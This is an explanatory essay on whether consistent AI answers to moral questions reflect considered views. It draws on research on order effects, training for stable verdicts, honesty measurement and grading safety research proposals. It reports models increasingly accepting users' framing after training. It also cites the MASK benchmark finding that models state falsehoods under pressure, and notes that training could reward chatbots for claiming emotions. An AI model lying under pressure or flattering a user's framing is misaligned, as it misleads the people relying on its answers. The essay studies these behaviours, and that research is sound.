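The rise in accepting the user's framing is small, and the model scored its own replies on that measure. The larger Gemma model's scores for the same replies also showed a rise, from 54.3% to 58.6%. Because the two graders' rates differ tenfold, they are at most good evidence that the rate rose, not of how high it is. The benchmark also counts accepting the user's framing as a fault, though some users will have framed their problem fairly.

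De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to build on is whatever the user has supplied. Consistent with this, words like "must" and "should" became much more common in the training arguments, while "because" and "although" became rarer. But the researchers didn't test whether the firmer style caused the model to accept more of the user's framing.

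The gain in stability didn't extend to the model's other job, grading human-written arguments. Its choice changed with the order of the arguments 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% after. Training treated those changes as ties, so it didn't discourage them.

### What the fall in flips measures

Presentation flips include some run-to-run variation, even though the prompts are not identical. The experiment ran at a temperature of 0.7 with reasoning on, so some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. As with a change of mode, the flip rate is the average run-to-run disagreement plus the effect of the change itself.

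Either part could account for the result. A model that ignored the order but gave its usual verdict on each dilemma in only 92% of runs would show a flip rate of 14.3%. If training raised that share to 97%, the flip rate would fall to about 6.6%. A weaker preference for the first or second option could cause the same fall without any change in run-to-run stability. Asking each question twice in each order would separate the two explanations, both for this result and for the 2.1% with worked examples.

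### Whether steadier answers have to be worse

The DeepMind experiment shows that training can make verdicts more stable without improving the judgment behind them, but not that this must happen. It covers one small model, with one training run per version, and the versions differed more in quality than in stability. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues let training adjust the reasoning trace too, flips stayed about as rare, and the model recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points it had lost on the fables. It also sided with the narrator 3.7 points more often and accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

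The evidence for worked examples is also mixed. The examples for the advice posts reduced siding with the narrator from 45.3% to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose more than fivefold. The 2.1% flip rate came from a different set of examples, written for the dilemmas. With those, the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5. A low flip rate is also easy to get, since even four randomly chosen examples cut it to 4.3%.

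In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Baidu improved both the stability and quality of Qwen3 graders by rewarding them for agreeing with a label built from their own votes in the current and earlier rounds. If the current votes and past labels for a pair of answers cancelled out, the model earned no reward. It earned a small bonus for explanations that resembled its other explanations of the same pair. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five grader benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for the same model trained on human labels. Liang and colleagues also report more consistent outputs and less bias towards answers in one position.

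Agreeing with the majority helps when a model is already right more often than wrong, as this one probably was on these benchmarks, which have reference verdicts. Where developers also have reference verdicts for training, they can reward stability and correctness together. *J1* (2025) describes a grader that is rewarded only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation. A grader that always chose the first response would get no reward, however stable it was. This kind of reward requires a correct verdict, which nobody can supply for the resort guest's dilemma.

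## What a stable answer shows about the model

Suppose the resort guest asks the same question in 20 new conversations and gets "yes" every time. It would be natural to think that the model has a settled position and that the guest can rely on it. The argument has four steps:

1. An answer is evidence of a settled position only if the model would give it again.
2. One run can't show whether it would.
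3. So anyone who wants evidence of a settled position has to repeat the question.
4. The model repeated its answer, so it has a settled position that deserves some trust.

The first three steps make repetition necessary. The fourth treats it as sufficient, which doesn't follow.

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) applies the first three steps to a model's statements about its own pains or desires. Such states might give a model moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. Perez and Long argue that contradictory answers to the same resampled prompt would undermine a self-report. Claims about experience may often fail this test, since Balani and Panda found that Gemini's answers varied most on that subject. But failing it doesn't show that the state is absent. In Perez and Long's example, a parrot that utters both "I can feel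 pain" and "I cannot feel pain" plausibly does feel pain, but we would need evidence other than its utterances.

Passing the test may also show little. A view is *considered*, as the term is used here, if it rests on the facts of the case, so that it would change if the relevant facts did. Suppose there is a 50% chance at the start that the model has a considered view, and that a considered view would produce 20 matching answers 95% of the time, while other causes would do so 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, 20 matching answers raise the chance of a considered view to only 58%, because the odds are 0.95 to 0.70. If the answers don't all match, the odds are 0.05 to 0.30 and the chance falls to 14%. These figures are invented. The 70% matters most, and a model can be stable without a considered view in at least four ways.

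### Stable for other reasons

A model may give a stable answer because it has memorised a consensus. This may be why GPT-4o-mini almost always said yes to pulling the lever in Himmelreich's test. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 66 use fixed sets of cases. They warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available ones. Changing a fact that matters would test for memorisation. If the five people on the main track are already dead, diverting the trolley saves nobody, and a model that still says "pull the lever" is probably repeating a memorised answer.

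Training can also make a model repeat the same refusal or stock phrase. Perez and Long point out that developers could reward a model for statements that match their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about AI consciousness. A company that trains a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users could also accidentally reward it for claiming emotions. Either model might give the same self-report in every run, and further runs would only confirm the effect of the training. Perez and Long suggest detecting such self-reports during training and discarding them, so that the model gets no reward for either answer.

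A third possibility is that the model responds in much the same way whatever the question. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. Other models sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Reasoning at stages 1 and 2 appeals to punishment and self-interest, at stages 3 and 4 to social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and hypothesize that training has taught the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it.

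Every model had an intraclass correlation above 0.90 across dilemmas, and they conclude from this that the models' responses to different dilemmas are logically indistinguishable. This statistic is an odd choice because, as with the school essays, it is high when the things being rated differ a lot and would normally be low if everything a model wrote scored almost the same. The averages are easier to interpret. The trolley problem had the highest mean stage, 5.61, and the stolen-food dilemma the lowest, 5.28, a narrow range on a six-stage scale.

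Even so, similar stages don't imply similar verdicts. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can argue from principle both for and against stealing food. A model could weigh each dilemma carefully, reach different verdicts and still be scored at stage 5 or 6 every time, as many moral philosophers presumably would. The study is therefore good evidence that the style of moral argument is nearly constant, but weak evidence that the models ignore the content of the question. The stage also showed no statistically significant difference between prompts that asked directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for a moral philosopher's answer (p = 0.15).

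Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fit lower-stage reasoning better, which bears more directly on whether the stated reasons produce the verdict. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the cause, and it is debatable whether a choice can have a stage at all.

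The fourth possibility is that the model repeats a falsehood. We usually can't tell whether an answer to a moral question is false, but researchers who study honesty on factual questions have had to deal with this problem.

### What honesty research does with repetition

To lie is to say something you don't believe, intending someone else to believe it. Detecting a model's lies therefore requires knowing what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer this by questioning the model repeatedly. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. It then gets a neutral question about the fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, the model also gets two indirect questions about related details. Another model identifies the answer each response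 commits to.

If the model's neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record "no belief", and its statement under pressure can't count as a lie. If the neutral answers agree, the statement counts as a lie when it contradicts them. Stability here establishes what the model's position is, but not whether the position is any good. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that says in every neutral run, and again under pressure, that the Great Wall of China was built mainly as a symbol is honest but inaccurate.

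Some apparent lies will be run-to-run noise, and we can work out how many. Suppose that pressure has no effect and the model gives one of two answers with probability p every time. Treating the indirect questions as repeats, the benchmark records a lie when all five neutral answers match and the one under pressure differs:

p⁵(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵p

This is never more than about 7%, or 12.5% for numerical facts, which get only the three neutral questions. Among the ten models in the main table, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, so noise can't account for most of them. GPT-4o's later answers also support the method. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether its previous response had been truthful, its reply matched their label in 83.6% of cases.

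The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an example with no stable belief counts in the model's favour. A model that answered every yes-or-no item by flipping a coin would lie on about 3% of them and score about 97% for honesty. Ren and colleagues report the "no belief" cases in one group with evasions and refusals. These cases are worth checking when comparing models, particularly if reasoning changes how often the neutral answers agree.

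Repeating a question shows how strongly the model leans towards an answer, but not how well the answer fits with everything else the model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally likely, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. It might affirm both true statements in every run, yet the one about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

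γ(P) = the share of statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

where t is the probability above which a statement counts as believed. They estimated these probabilities from the internal activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The probability of P on its own typically explained less than half of the variation in γ. When they challenged the models in conversation, beliefs with low γ moved more than equally probable beliefs with high γ in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

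Neither method transfers easily to the guest's dilemma, because Dies and colleagues trained their estimator on statements labelled true or false, and Ren and colleagues left out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated. But we can test for lying without knowing the correct answer, as long as we know the model's own position. We could ask the model for a verdict on the dilemma in several neutral runs, then give it the job of answering guests' emails for the resort and ask again. If it said "expose them" in every neutral run and now advises silence, its advice to the guest differs from its usual verdict. The test works only on dilemmas where the neutral verdict is stable, though that verdict needn't be well considered.

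### Balanced questions and stated confidence

Step 1 of the argument is less secure than it looks. A model might weigh a dilemma carefully, find the two sides nearly equal, and give different answers in different runs because the question demands a yes or a no. In Huang's model of forced choices, this happens whenever the two options are about equally acceptable. The reasoning model's settled position would then be that the case is close, which one word can't express. An answer of "60/40 in favour of exposing them" in every run would be stable and more informative than a verdict. The 95% in the Bayes calculation is therefore much too high for balanced questions, and a split on them should count for much less against a considered view.

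We can compare a model's stated confidence with the verdicts it gives across runs. Suppose three models answer the guest 20 times each, each time giving a verdict and the probability that "yes" is the better answer. The figures are again illustrative.

| Model | Verdicts | Stated probability that "yes" is better |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 yes, 8 no | 60% in every run |
| B | 12 yes, 8 no | 90% with each "yes", 10% with each "no" |
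| C | 20 yes | 60% in every run |

Model A's reports match how often it reaches each verdict across runs, so a guest who asks once learns roughly how the other runs would split, even if the verdict in that run is "no".

Model B states 90% confidence in whichever verdict it has just given, although two of its runs agree only 49% of the time (94 of the 190 pairs). Its mean stated probability of "yes" is 58%, close to the actual share of runs that answered "yes", so averaging would hide the overconfidence, and stated confidence has to be checked run by run. We should expect this pattern from a reasoning model whose traces each reach a firm conclusion, because the model states its confidence with its own argument already in context.

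Model C looks underconfident but may be consistent. Someone who thinks "yes" has a 60% chance of being the better answer should say "yes" every time, not 60% of the time. So a mismatch between a model's confidence in a verdict and how often it gives that verdict isn't always a fault.

A better question would be, "If I asked you this in 20 new conversations, how many times would you say yes?" C should answer 20, and A and B should answer 12. This question has a known correct answer even though the dilemma doesn't. Perez and Long's main proposal is to train models on many questions like this, about themselves and with known answers, in the hope that they learn to report accurately on states that nobody can check. They cite earlier work that trained a model to state how likely its answers were to be correct.

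If a model answers yes in 12 of 20 runs, its true share of yeses is very unlikely to be 90%. A model with that share would give 12 or fewer yeses in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 20 runs. But 12 yeses are compatible with any true share from about 39% to 78%, so 20 runs aren't enough to distinguish a 60/40 split from an even one, which would take about 100.

"60/40" could itself be a stock phrase. A model that gives it for every dilemma is as insensitive to the differences between dilemmas as one that always answers yes. Researchers can test for this by asking about many dilemmas and checking whether the stated splits rise and fall with the splits observed across repeated runs.

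### Stability that comes from the format

Repeating a question in the same format can't show whether the verdict depends on that format. For example, when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant in the trolley question, GPT-4o-mini still mostly answered "yes". Repeating only one version would have made the model seem to have a firm view on whether to pull the lever.

Snoswell and colleagues raise a broader objection of this kind. Nearly all the papers they surveyed use what they call moral packaging, where the scenario's morally relevant features are already picked out. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to notice the moral problem themselves. The resort guest asks outright whether to expose the practices. A model that drafts the resort's replies to reviews might come across the same practices in an attachment without being asked to judge them.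 Giving the guest the same answer twenty times is no evidence that the model would raise the matter there.

Survey answers still have some value despite this objection, because many people ask models outright for advice, and the survey format is close to that situation. Newer models also take sides when they aren't restricted to two options, as Huang's free-text responses showed. But forced-choice answers can't support a claim about the model's values in general, however many times the question is repeated.

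Perez and Long note that if a model takes on different personas in different contexts, contradictory self-reports could each be true in their own context. This might excuse a difference between two prompts, but it is a weaker excuse for a difference between runs of the same prompt, where only the text the model has sampled so far differs.

Of the 69 papers, 52 compare verdicts with some reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single truth to compare with. They would rather test whether verdicts are consistent and fall within the range that reasonable people could accept. 28 papers test consistency across similar cases or repeated queries, but only 10 test reasonableness. Researchers who give up the reference standard need to test reasonableness too, because a model can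 be consistent by reciting, refusing or always saying yes. Training can also make verdicts more consistent without improving judgment, as it did in the DeepMind experiment with moral arguments.

### Grading safety research

Some AI companies hope to automate part of AI safety research, which would require models that can tell good research plans from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included two proposals as a pair only if the same researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both, which left 92 pairs.

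The filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. At maximum reasoning effort, the 19 models they tested agreed with the label 41% to 60% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did best.

Ninety-two pairs are too few to rank the models. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is also roughly the standard deviation of the 19 models' scores, so much of the spread could be luck. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

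TASTE tests validity, but Baig and colleagues also measured stability on the same pairs of proposals. They asked each model for the probability that one proposal was better, then recorded how much that probability changed, on average, when they asked again with the proposals in the same order and when they reversed the order. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Shift, same order (points) | Shift, order reversed (points) | Agreement with researchers |
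|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 6 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 12 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 24 | 41% |

The first column of figures gives the noise floor, or how much the probabilities move when we ask the same question again. Many studies of presentation flips lack this baseline. Reversing the order moved Gemini's probabilities by 24 points, but repeating the question moved them by 19, so the 24 points alone would overstate the bias. Reversing the order had no visible effect beyond noise for Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5, but clearly had one for Opus 4.6.

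Across all 19 models, the steadier ones tended to agree with the researchers more, but the connection was loose. The correlation between agreement and how much a model's answers shifted when the order was reversed was −0.46, and the trend was weaker for repeats in the same order. Opus 4.6 was among the steadiest models on repeats and scored 45% on agreement, while Haiku 4.5 moved three times as much and scored 56%.

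Some of the models' errors were systematic. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models still focused on this when both proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31% of the time, compared with 69% on the other 74. Hiding the question raised the average agreement of five leading models on the 18 pairs by 17 points. A grader that makes this mistake will tend to repeat it across runs, so a majority vote won't remove it.

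A model that often disagrees with the researchers doesn't necessarily have poor judgment. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this kind of set-up gave either side enough resources to form a considered opinion. But TASTE's labels aren't arbitrary, and Fable 5 matched them only 64% of the time even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label.

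Repeated verdicts would help to explain a score near chance. A grader that chooses at random would score about 50%, but so would one that gives the same verdict in every run and matches the researchers on half the pairs. The second grader has firm preferences that differ from the researchers', and it would be worth finding out why. The published shifts in probability don't distinguish the two graders, because a shift of 4 points can reverse a verdict at 51% but not one at 80%.

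Repeated runs would also show how extra reasoning raised Fable 5's agreement with the researchers from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. Running every pair ten times, in both orders and at both effort levels, would take 3,680 judgments. If the low-effort verdicts vary a lot between runs, the extra reasoning may mostly have strengthened an existing lean, and a vote over several low-effort runs could recover part of the gain. If they are as repeatable as the maximum-effort verdicts, the extra reasoning changed which proposals the model prefers.
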